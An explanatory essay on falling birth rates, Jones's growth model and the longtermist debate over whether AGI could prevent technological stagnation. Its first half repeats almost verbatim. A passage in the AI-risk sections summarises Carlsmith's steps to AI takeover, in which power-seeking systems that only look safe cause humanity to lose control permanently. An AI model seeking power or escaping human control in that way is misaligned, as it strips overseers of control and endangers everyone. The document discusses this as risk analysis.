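# Population Decline, Technological Stagnation and AI: The Debate Among Longtermists and Effective Altruists

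## Why would fewer births slow technological progress?

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat improving the long-term future as one of their main moral priorities. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists worry mostly about sudden disasters, such as a pandemic, an asteroid impact or a war lost to AI. Some now also worry about a slower danger. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and if each generation is smaller than the last, people may produce too few new ideas to keep technology advancing.

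In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that fewer births would slow technological progress, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including research, could keep progress going. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears reply in *With a Whimper* (2023), a chapter written for longtermists, that nobody should feel sure AGI will do so. Both sides start from the same idea in growth economics, that the speed of technological progress depends on the number of people alive.

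### Births and population today

Demographers track births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation is as large as the one before. It is slightly above two because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In 2024, fertility was already below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which held 68 percent of the world's population, according to UN figures in *Did you know?*, a feature in the online demography magazine N-IUSSP.

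Low fertility takes decades to shrink a population, because the large generations born in the 1980s and 1990s have had their children while their own parents are still alive. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and its Population Division still listed that projection as current in October 2026.

Some economists think it is too high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2023. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a newer paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the peak in world population at 2056. A difference of three decades matters little to an argument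 about centuries, but it is a long time in which to develop something that might replace the missing researchers.

After the peak comes depopulation, if fertility stays low: a sustained fall in world population, generation after generation.

### Ideas and the people who find them

Economists call ideas like the Pythagorean theorem non-rival, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Geruso and Spears point out that the theorem stays fully available to everyone else, however many builders use a 3-4-5 triangle to lay out a right angle. When a builder uses a length of timber, by contrast, less is left for the next builder.

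Population size matters because ideas are non-rival. Twice as many people find more ideas, and every one of them can use all of those ideas. If ideas were like timber, twice as many people would find twice as much, but each person's share would stay the same. Ideas also cross borders, so the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) argues in *The End of Economic Growth* that living standards in any one country depend on the combined population of all idea-producing countries. Italy can have few children and still use ideas from abroad, but the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

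A second force works against the first. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping productivity growing at a steady rate takes more and more research. Jones measures this effect using Bloom and colleagues (2020), who estimated across a range of case studies how quickly a given amount of research becomes less effective at raising productivity.

### Jones's model

Jones puts the two forces into one equation. Let N be the population and A the stock of ideas. Then

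growth rate of A = αN · A^(−β)

Here α is a constant that relates the number of people to the ideas they produce, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. In the simplest version, output per person equals A, so A also stands for productivity and income. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3. At that value, each time productivity doubles, the growth rate that a fixed population can sustain falls to one-eighth of its previous level.

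Suppose first that N grows at a steady rate n. A larger A slows productivity growth and a larger N speeds it up. The two effects balance when A^β grows as fast as N, which happens when A grows at the rate n/β. If population grows by 1 percent a year and β = 3, productivity grows by a third of a percent a year, indefinitely.

With N constant, nothing offsets the drag. Productivity still rises without limit, but ever more slowly.

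For a shrinking population it helps to rearrange the equation. Multiply both sides by A^β and add up over time, and the result is

A^β = A₀^β + αβ × (person-years lived since the start)

where A₀ is the initial stock of ideas. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, draws out what this means: the level of technology depends only on how many years of human life people have lived so far, whatever path the population took to get there. If N shrinks at a constant rate η, the person-years still to come add up to N₀/η, where N₀ is the initial population. That is a finite number however long one waits. A finite supply of person-years yields a finite supply of ideas, so A approaches a ceiling:

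ceiling = A₀(1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

with g₀ standing for the growth rate of A at the start. (Jones's own formula has one more parameter, λ, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Setting λ = 1 gives the version here.)

### A worked example

Geruso and Spears base their main illustration on a fertility rate of 1.66, the US figure for 2020. At that rate, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last. With roughly thirty years between generations, the population shrinks by about 0.7 percent a year.

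If g₀ is 1 percent and β is 3, then βg₀/η is 0.03/0.007, or about 4.29, and the ceiling is the cube root of 5.29, or about 1.74. Productivity never rises more than about 74 percent above its level when the decline began.

If the population shrinks by 0.7 percent a year, the person-years still to be lived will total about 143 times the starting population, short of the 233 times needed to double productivity.

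The same equation gives productivity's path to the ceiling, shown here with the paths for two other populations that start from the same point. Productivity starts at 1.

| Years from the start | Shrinking 0.7% a year | Constant | Growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| 300 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 3.88 |
| Limit | 1.74 | none | none |

For the first fifty years, the shrinking world is hardly poorer than the stable one. The gap opens over centuries, which is why the model worries longtermists more than people with shorter planning horizons, such as finance ministers. A stable population also produces much less growth than an expanding one, so stabilization avoids the ceiling but doesn't restore past growth rates.

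The existence of a ceiling is much more certain than the 74 percent figure. If fertility were 1.2, roughly East Asia's present level, the population would shrink by about 1.8 percent a year and the ceiling would fall to 39 percent above the starting level. The choice of β matters more. With β = 1, the ceiling is 143 percent above the starting level. Even with β = 0, where ideas do not get harder to find, productivity stops growing at a little over four times its starting level.

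Jones reports a similar spread. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, he finds that income levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's level, or 170 percent above it when β = 0. He says productivity would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level, but his formula gives those figures for a decline of 0.5 percent a year. For a decline of 1 percent, it gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

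### What the model takes for granted

In this calculation, fertility never recovers. Jones argues that it might not recover by itself because parents consider what a child means to them, but not the ideas the child may one day contribute to everyone. Economists call this an externality, and it can lead families to have fewer children than would be best for society.

Productivity would grow slowly even if the population eventually stopped shrinking. If the population in the example shrinks for two hundred years and then holds steady at a quarter of its original size, productivity no longer has a ceiling, but it then grows by only 0.06 percent a year.

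Jones also asks what a planner should do who cares about both income and the number of descendants, and who also counts the value of future ideas. If the planner acts early, the best policy raises fertility, and population and income grow together without end. If the planner waits too long, so few people remain relative to existing knowledge that an extra child's ideas are worth almost nothing, and even the best policy lets the population dwindle. In Jones's main calibration, with population falling by 0.5 percent a year, that point comes when productivity growth drops to about 0.1 percent, which takes around 240 years starting from 1 percent growth. The result depends on how much people value having descendants, which nobody has measured well, so I would put less weight on it than on the ceiling.

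## Why would fewer births slow technological progress?

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat improving the long-term future as one of their main moral priorities. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Longtermists have mostly worried about sudden disasters, such as a pandemic or an asteroid strike. Some now also worry about a slower danger, the fall in birth rates almost everywhere. If each generation is smaller than the last, people may produce too few new ideas to keep technology advancing.

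In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that fewer births would slow technological progress. He suggested a possible solution in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including research. In *With a Whimper*, a chapter written for longtermists, the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears (2023) reply that nobody should be sure AGI will solve the problem. Both sides start from the same idea in growth economics, that the speed of technological progress depends on the number of people alive.

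### Births and population today

Demographers track births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation is as large as the one before. It is slightly above two because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and because some girls die before they can have children.

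The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to UN figures reported in *Did you know?*, a feature in the online demography magazine N-IUSSP, 131 of 237 countries and areas had fertility below 2.1 in 2024, and 68 percent of the world's people lived in them.

Low fertility takes decades to shrink a population, because the large generations born in the 1980s and 1990s have had their children while their own parents are still alive. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the UN Population Division still listed that projection as current in October 2026.

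Some economists expect the peak much sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2023 and that his forecast coincides with the UN's low-fertility scenario. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports on a newer paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the peak at 2056. A difference of three decades matters little to an argument about centuries, but it is a long time in the development of anything that might replace the missing researchers.

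If fertility stays low after the peak, depopulation follows: a sustained fall in world population, generation after generation.

### Ideas and the people who find them

Economists call ideas like the Pythagorean theorem non-rival because one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Geruso and Spears point out that the theorem stays fully available however many builders use a 3-4-5 triangle to lay out a right angle. By contrast, a length of timber that one builder uses leaves less for the next.

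Population size matters because ideas are non-rival. Twice as many people find more ideas, and each person can use all of them. If ideas were like timber, twice as many people would find twice as much, but each person's share would stay the same. Ideas also cross borders, so the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) argues in *The End of Economic Growth* that the population that matters for living standards in any one country is the combined population of all idea-producing countries. Italy can have few children and still use ideas from abroad, but the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

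A second force works against the first. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping productivity growing at a steady rate takes more and more research. Jones measures this using Bloom and colleagues (2020), who estimated across a range of case studies how quickly a given amount of research becomes less effective at raising productivity.

### Jones's model

Jones puts the two forces into one equation. Let N be the population and A the stock of ideas. Then

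growth rate of A = αN · A^(−β)

Here α is a constant that scales how many ideas people produce, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. In the simplest version, output per person equals A, so A also stands for productivity and income. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3. At that value, if the population stays fixed, each doubling of productivity cuts the rate of productivity growth to one-eighth of its previous level.

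Suppose first that N grows at a steady rate n. A larger A slows growth and a larger N speeds it up, and the two effects balance when A^β grows as fast as N, which means A grows at the rate n/β. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and β = 3, productivity grows by a third of a percent a year, indefinitely.

With N constant, nothing offsets the drag. Productivity still rises without limit, but ever more slowly.

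For a shrinking population it helps to rearrange the equation. Multiply both sides by A^β and add up over time, and the result is

A^β = A₀^β + αβ × (person-years lived since the start)

where A₀ is the initial stock of ideas. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, draws out what this means: the level of technology depends only on how many years of human life people have lived so far, whatever path the population took to get there. If N shrinks at a constant rate η, the person-years still to come add up to N₀/η, where N₀ is the initial population. That is a finite number however long one waits. A finite supply of person-years yields a finite supply of ideas, so A approaches a ceiling:

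ceiling = A₀(1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

with g₀ standing for the growth rate of A at the start. (Jones's own formula has one more parameter, λ, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Setting λ = 1 gives the version here.) Close to the ceiling, growth all but stops. A long period of that kind is what economists mean by stagnation.

### A worked example

Geruso and Spears use a fertility rate of 1.66, the US figure for 2020, for their main illustration. At that rate, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last. With roughly thirty years between generations, the population shrinks by about 0.7 percent a year.

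If g₀ is 1 percent, β is 3 and η is 0.7 percent, then βg₀/η is 0.03/0.007, or about 4.29. The ceiling is the cube root of 5.29, or about 1.74, so productivity never rises more than about 74 percent above its level when the decline began.

If the population shrinks by 0.7 percent a year, the person-years still to be lived will total about what a constant population of the starting size would live in 143 years. Doubling productivity would take 233 years' worth, so the shrinking population would never double it.

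The same equation gives the path to the ceiling. It is shown here beside the paths for two other populations that start from the same point, where productivity is 1.

| Years from the start | Shrinking 0.7% a year | Constant | Growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| 300 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 3.88 |
| Limit | 1.74 | none | none |

For the first fifty years, the shrinking world is hardly poorer than the stable one, but the gap widens over centuries. The economy also grows considerably more slowly with a stable population than with an expanding one, so stabilization avoids the ceiling but doesn't restore past growth rates.

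The conclusion that productivity has a ceiling is much more robust than any estimate of the ceiling's height. If fertility is 1.2, roughly East Asia's present level, the population shrinks by about 1.8 percent a year and the ceiling falls to 39 percent above the starting level. The choice of β matters at least as much. With β = 1, the ceiling is 143 percent above the starting level. Even with β = 0, where ideas do not get harder to find, productivity stops growing at a little over four times its starting level.

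Jones reports a similar spread. He finds that if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's level, or 170 percent when β = 0. He also says productivity takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its plateau, but his formula gives those figures for a decline of 0.5 percent a year, and roughly 49 to 73 years for a decline of 1 percent.

### What the model takes for granted

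In this calculation fertility never recovers. According to Jones, it might not recover by itself because parents consider what a child means to them but not the ideas the child may later contribute to society. Economists call this an externality, and it means that families can have fewer children than would be best for everyone.

Stabilizing the population late would also restore only slow growth. If the population in the example shrinks for two hundred years and then holds steady at a quarter of its original size, productivity no longer has a ceiling, but it grows by only 0.06 percent a year at first, and that rate keeps falling.

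Jones also asks what policy is best for a planner who cares about both income and the number of descendants, and who counts the value of future ideas. A planner who acts early raises fertility, and population and income then grow together without end. If the planner acts too late, so few people remain relative to existing knowledge that an extra child's ideas are worth almost nothing, and even the best policy leads to a dwindling population. In Jones's main calibration, with population falling by 0.5 percent a year, this change comes when productivity growth drops to about 0.1 percent, which takes around 240 years starting from 1 percent growth. This result depends on assumptions about how much people value having descendants, so it is less certain than the ceiling itself.

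The model also fixes the share of people who do research (strictly, everyone in it both works and has ideas), but in reality that share can rise. In another paper, summarized in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. Many people with such talent now live in countries that cannot yet train or employ them as researchers.

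Bringing them into research could delay stagnation for a long time. Doubling the world's research effort, the total amount of work that goes into finding new ideas, would offset about a century of population decline at 0.7 percent a year. In the worked example, a lasting doubling at the outset raises the ceiling from 74 to 112 percent above the start. But the share of people in research cannot rise forever, and rich countries have already drawn heavily on one-off gains like this. By Jones's rough accounting, which For Our Posterity also quotes, temporary sources supplied about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth since the 1950s.

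Better schooling has a similar limit. Each generation starts learning from scratch and spends perhaps sixteen years in education, which can keep skills at a high level but gives no reason to expect them to grow exponentially.

Jones's model is too optimistic because it assumes that knowledge is never lost. Small populations have lost technology before, as happened in Tasmania over thousands of years. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards in a depopulating world would fall instead of levelling off.

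The last assumption is that only people have ideas, but Jones acknowledges that AI could add enough research effort to keep living standards rising while the population falls.

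## Why did MacAskill fear stagnation, and could AGI prevent it?

In 2022 MacAskill thought stagnation was the most likely course for this century. He gave a 35 percent chance to growth slowing towards a halt and 30 percent to growth speeding up, perhaps because of AI. He gave 25 percent to growth continuing at 2 to 4 percent a year, and 10 percent to a catastrophe that kills billions. The figures are in the online *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, where he adds that a reasonable person could hold very different views.

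### From fewer researchers to a dangerous plateau

MacAskill starts from the premise that discoveries are getting harder to make. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took thousands of people and about $5 billion. By MacAskill's rough calculation, the population able to contribute to frontier research has grown at least fifteenfold since 1800, and the share of it doing research perhaps thirtyfold. Research effort has therefore grown about 500-fold, yet productivity in the leading economies grows no faster than it did in 1800, so a given amount of research now raises productivity about one five-hundredth as fast.

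He assumes that research effort must quadruple each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace. In Jones's equation that means β = 2, which is lower than the 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimate. If research effort stays fixed instead and one doubling takes 10 years, the next three take 40, 160 and 640 years, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the chapter.

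Population decline then removes the main source of extra researchers. MacAskill relied on a 2020 projection in *The Lancet* in which world population peaks soon after mid-century and falls substantially by 2100. He compares the result to a world whose only new technologies come from Switzerland. The philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes that passage in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) and objects that neither MacAskill nor Jones considers educating most of the world to Swiss standards. Such education would delay stagnation but could not prevent it. Schliesser also warns that small errors in a growth model matter more the further ahead one looks. I find this objection harder to answer, and Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast.

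A single country could end stagnation, and MacAskill expects that some culture eventually would, but he doubts that it would happen soon. Modern secular culture is already making societies more alike, and a global culture hostile to science would leave few places where progress could restart. With a smaller world population, an unusual country would have to achieve more alone. Governments would also have little economic reason to raise birth rates, because a larger population would take hundreds of years to produce better technology. Stagnation might even change what people value. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes a passage on how a stagnant world would reward critical thinking less and favour "hierarchy and conformity".

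To illustrate how long stagnation could last, MacAskill supposes a 90 percent chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The average length is then over a thousand years.

Those years would be dangerous because people can already build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens but have no good defence against either. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of What We Owe The Future (2022), compares spending millennia at this level of technology to buying many lottery tickets for the destruction of the world. Longtermists call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

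### How a small risk adds up

MacAskill put the risk that civilization ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, excluding AI takeover. If that risk, p, stays the same every century while technology stagnates, the chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − p)^t.

| Length of stagnation | Total risk at 0.1% a century | Total risk at 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 10% |
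| 10,000 years | 10% | 63% |

MacAskill gives a stagnation a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years. With those odds, the total risk is about 8 percent at the higher rate and 1 percent at the lower. Almost four-fifths of the 8 percent comes from the ten-thousand-year case. By his own numbers, then, a two-century stagnation is a minor danger, and his argument depends mainly on the chance of a very long one.

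He adds in the notes that this risk is additional, because a civilization that emerges from stagnation still faces the dangers of later inventions that it would have faced anyway.

### How AGI changes the growth equation

MacAskill considered several ways out of stagnation. Birth rates might recover. Scientists might clone people with Einstein's abilities or use genetic engineering to produce better researchers, but he expected laws and social norms to prevent this and thought that might be for the best. The most important way out was AGI. In 2022, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization he co-founded, that the supply of human research labour limits how fast technology advances, and that AI could remove that limit.

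In Jones's equation, machine researchers simply join the human ones. Let M be their number, counted by how many people it would take to do the same work:

growth rate of A = α(N + M) · A^(−β)

Productivity had a ceiling because the supply of person-years was finite. If M merely stays constant, machine-years keep accumulating after the human population has dwindled, and the ceiling disappears.

Steady growth requires much more. With β = 3, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep productivity growing at 1 percent. Over a century, research effort would have to increase twentyfold, while a human population shrinking by 0.7 percent a year would halve. Machines would then be doing about 98 percent of the world's research.

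Better technology also makes it cheaper to run more machine researchers. If their number rises eightfold each time productivity doubles, growth holds steady even with no people. If it rises faster, growth accelerates.

All of this assumes that machines can replace people in every part of research. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Ben Jones describes how he, Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion put AI into a range of standard growth models to see which assumptions each outcome requires. If a tenth of all research work still needs a person, and no other work can substitute for it, total research effort can never exceed ten times what people alone could supply, and that limit falls as the population shrinks. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold boost to research effort raises the ceiling on productivity from 1.74 to about 3.5 times the starting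 level but does not remove it.

MacAskill was not certain that AGI would arrive in time. He considered a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2050 plausible, but the forecasts he drew on varied widely. Tom Davidson, who looked at how often comparable research efforts had succeeded, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at around 20 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who compared computers with biological brains, could see herself putting it anywhere from 60 to 90 percent.

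### Lifland's objection

The forecaster Eli Lifland thought MacAskill was badly wrong about this. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the chance of stagnation this century at 5 percent. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, including Lifland, also reached a combined estimate of 5 percent, with individual answers ranging from 1 to 10 percent.

Most of the gap comes from AI. Lifland estimated an 80 percent chance of transformative AI, a concept close to AGI, by 2100. If such AI rules out stagnation, the chance of stagnation is at most 20 percent. Lifland inferred from MacAskill's growth scenarios that MacAskill gave transformative AI only about a 33 percent chance.

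They also disagreed about the chance of stagnation without such AI, which Lifland put at 25 percent and MacAskill's figures imply is about 52 percent. Lifland expected some countries to drop their taboos on cloning and genetic enhancement once stagnation loomed, because the first to do so could become a world power. He also doubted that research had become as unproductive as MacAskill thought, because new fields such as deep learning open up easy discoveries and productivity statistics miss much of the value of software. MacAskill had already argued in his notes that earlier statistics missed even more, including much of the benefit of the telephone and running water, but Lifland had read this and was not convinced.

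Lifland expected a stagnation to last about 600 years on average, and gave it less than a 2 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years or more. Population decline can last only if nearly every culture keeps having few children, since otherwise a handful of high-fertility groups would grow until they dominated. Because he thought stagnation was less likely and would be shorter than MacAskill did, Lifland concluded that MacAskill had overestimated the extinction risk from it about tenfold.

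On AI takeover the difference ran the other way. MacAskill put the chance at about 3 percent this century, and Lifland at 35 percent. Lifland got there by multiplying six probabilities, using steps laid out by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

- AI that can plan and outdo people at gaining power becomes feasible by 2100 (80 percent).
- Developers have strong incentives to build and use it (85 percent).
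- Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that only look safe (75 percent).
- Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage (90 percent).
- Humanity permanently loses control (80 percent).
- The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the product is very sensitive to these judgements. Carlsmith first estimated 5 percent for the period to 2070 and later raised it to over 10 percent, while two of his reviewers estimated 65 percent or more.

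MacAskill has responded to Lifland's complaint that readers would misunderstand longtermist priorities. In published comments on the book, which Lifland quotes, he agreed that he had said little about priorities and explained that he wanted to persuade newcomers that anyone can improve the long-term future at all. He also said that he, like most people working on existential risk, thought the large majority of it came from AI. He didn't use these comments to defend his 35 percent estimate for stagnation, which I think was too high even by the standards of 2022, given how widely the AGI forecasts in his own notes varied.

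### Is an end to growth a danger at all?

The philosopher Rupert Read rejects the premise that both men share. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (2023), he and Émile Torres argue that "stagnation" is a loaded word for what ecological economists call a steady state, in which a society keeps changing without continuing to grow. They think growth itself is the threat, because people have already pushed the climate and other natural systems past safe limits. They would like to see fewer births, and they think deciding not to build AGI should be an option. They point out that the treaties against biological and chemical weapons show that governments can give up dangerous technologies.

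Much of this misses MacAskill's argument, which doesn't depend on growth being good in itself. A steady-state society with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens still risks catastrophe every year, however content its people are.

But the objection does expose the assumption that the risk stays roughly constant. A society might reduce it through treaties and disarmament without inventing anything, and the total risk could then stay small. If the risk starts at 1 percent a century and halves every century after that, the total never reaches 2 percent. Read and Torres don't show that institutions could keep reducing the risk for thousands of years, but MacAskill would have to show that they couldn't.

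### AI research by late 2026

By 2025 MacAskill had moved his work to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he worked on "AGI preparedness", which means taking seriously the possibility of human-level AI within about five years and working out what problems very fast technological change would bring.

He and Fin Moorhouse set out the reasoning in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimated that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total intellectual work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. AI work would then increase roughly twentyfold or more every year, about the increase the world would need over a century to sustain 1 percent growth in the example above. But their estimate measures the quantity of AI work, and only AI that is good enough to do research adds to M.

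Evidence from 2026 suggests that some of it now is, most clearly in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. But mathematicians don't need laboratories or clinical trials, so the rest of science may not speed up as much.

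AI companies are also trying to automate their own research, with less uniform results. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. If people did the other 74 percent, the company got about a third more work done than its staff could have done alone. That is a large change for six months, but research is still far from independent of the number of people doing it.

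Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

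Some forecasters expect the remaining human role to disappear soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland co-wrote "AI 2027", so this forecast is not an independent check on his 2022 objection.

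AGI could arrive decades later than forecast without renewing MacAskill's original worry. Even Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who expect world population to peak decades earlier than the UN does, put the peak at 2056, and in the worked example a shrinking world is barely poorer than a stable one for the first fifty years. Depopulation could cause the stagnation he described only if AGI were delayed into the next century or proved impossible. That now looks much less likely than it did in 2022. However, none of the 2026 figures measures productivity in the wider economy, which is what A stands for in the equation.

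### Why AGI brings its own existential risk

AGI would end stagnation by doing research without human researchers, and it could also improve AI without them. In his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described how AI systems might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, because computers can be made larger while the skull limits the size of the human brain. AI systems might then control the future and pursue aims with no moral value.

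An AI takeover need not involve extinction. MacAskill argued that AI agents would continue civilization, but that it was an open question how good their civilization would be. Lifland thought there was at least a 95 percent chance that it would be bad if the AI's aims were not the ones people intended.

People could also keep control of AGI but use it badly. A single company or country might gain enormous power and lock in its values permanently. In 2022 this worried MacAskill considerably more than an AI takeover did. He put the chance that some set of values gets locked in this century at over 10 percent.

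A rough comparison of the 2022 figures suggests that AGI was at least as dangerous as the stagnation it was supposed to prevent, even on MacAskill's numbers. If he gave transformative AI a 33 percent chance and an AI takeover a 3 percent chance, his chance of a takeover once such AI exists was about 9 percent. Lifland's figures give about 44 percent. The risk from stagnation, using MacAskill's mix of possible lengths for it, was between 1 and 8 percent.

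That doesn't make stagnation the safer choice, because a civilization that stagnates and later recovers may build AGI anyway and face the same risk then. Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn how to control AI. In the book, MacAskill wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, and that one reason in favour was that it could prevent stagnation. Population decline now adds little to that reason, because it slows growth so gradually that developers could spend another twenty or thirty years making AGI safe with very little growth lost.

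## Why do Spears and Geruso refuse to count on AI?

Geruso and Spears accept that machines might one day do the work of human researchers, but they object to planning as if this were certain. They think the population could fall faster than most people realize, and that people benefit one another in ways AI may not replace. They first made this case to longtermists in a 2023 draft chapter, the final version of which appears in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They developed it further in their 2025 book, *After the Spike*.

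### Four-fifths of all births

*What We Owe the Future* contains several pages of stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. MacAskill would need five million figures to show everyone who could live if the population held at ten billion for 500 million years. Geruso and Spears calculate that three figures would be enough if world fertility settled at 1.66.

Spears and Geruso follow the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assume that every country moves to the same low birth rate over a few decades. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion more would be born under these assumptions.

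The total is finite for the same reason that total person-years are finite in Jones's model. Suppose one generation has 4 billion births, roughly what the present rate yields in thirty years, and each later generation is a fifth smaller. The births add up to 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + …, which never exceeds 4/0.2 = 20 billion. The full projection gives a higher total because fertility doesn't reach 1.66 until after 2100.

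In the draft, the authors repeat the exercise for other fertility rates:

| Long-run fertility | Where women had this rate in 2023 | Share of all births already past | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2240 | 2280 |
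| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2235 | 2270 |

The authors chose 10 million births a year as an arbitrary marker of a world that might struggle to sustain a complex economy. They note that annual births were last this low around 800 BCE. That comparison makes the future sound emptier than it would be, because far more children died young then. If people live to about eighty, a shrinking population with 10 million births a year would still have about a billion people, as many as in 1800.

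These dates follow from an assumption about fertility, and Spears and Geruso don't present them as a forecast. In *After the Spike*, excerpted in Literary Hub, they write that something would eventually end the decline. A catastrophe might kill a population too small to survive it, or living standards might collapse and bring back the higher birth rates of poorer times. They would prefer that people choose to stabilize the population, and they take no position on whether it should settle at three billion or six. But they calculate that each decade of delay in starting a recovery makes the final population 8 percent smaller.

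### Would birth rates recover?

Yearly birth rates can dip and rebound simply because women have their children later, so Spears and Geruso look at the average number of children women have over their lifetimes. Among countries with good records, that average has fallen below 1.9 in 26 cases according to the book, or 27 according to the draft. It hasn't risen above two again in any of them.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems. The count in the draft starts with women born in 1950, and women born much after 1980 may still have children, so it covers about one generation, while the projection runs for ten or more. The count also leaves out the mothers of the post-war baby boom. In *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), the podcast host Spencer Greenberg asked whether any country had significantly raised its birth rate. Spears brought up the American baby boom but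 said he wasn't sure what had happened to lifetime births. Many of the countries in the count also went through the same social changes at the same time, so they aren't 26 independent tests.

For the longer run, Spears and Geruso cite the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who put the chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300 at 90 percent. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, the political scientist Dave Karpf says Spears and Geruso are presenting futurism as social science. He knows of no hundred-year prediction by an economist that has held up. He imagines a world in 2175 with about 4 billion people and far more buildings than they need. People might respond to the extra space, he suggests, by having slightly larger families. He adds that a low birth rate today does not prevent later generations from choosing differently.

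Demographers do have a good record over shorter periods. The UN's 1990 projection of world population in 2025 was off by less than 4 percent. But it helped that many of the parents of the next few decades had already been born, an advantage that disappears over a century or two. Karpf is right that 90 percent is too confident. His own mechanism is doubtful too, because cheaper living has not led people to have more children. Spears told Greenberg that women who win lotteries later have no more children than women who play and lose. The authors' argument also doesn't require 90 percent confidence. Longtermists take much less likely dangers seriously, so even a one-in-three chance of centuries of decline would deserve attention if the decline did enough harm.

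A different objection is that some groups, such as the Amish, have large families and will eventually make up most of the population. Lifland used a version of this argument against MacAskill, and Greenberg pressed Spears on it at length. Spears conceded that it was mathematically possible. It would require each generation to stay in the group and keep having large families. Quebec's Catholics had very large families in the mid-twentieth century and then stopped. Geruso's grandmother, who came from that community, grew up in a family of perhaps nine children, while Geruso has one brother and one child.

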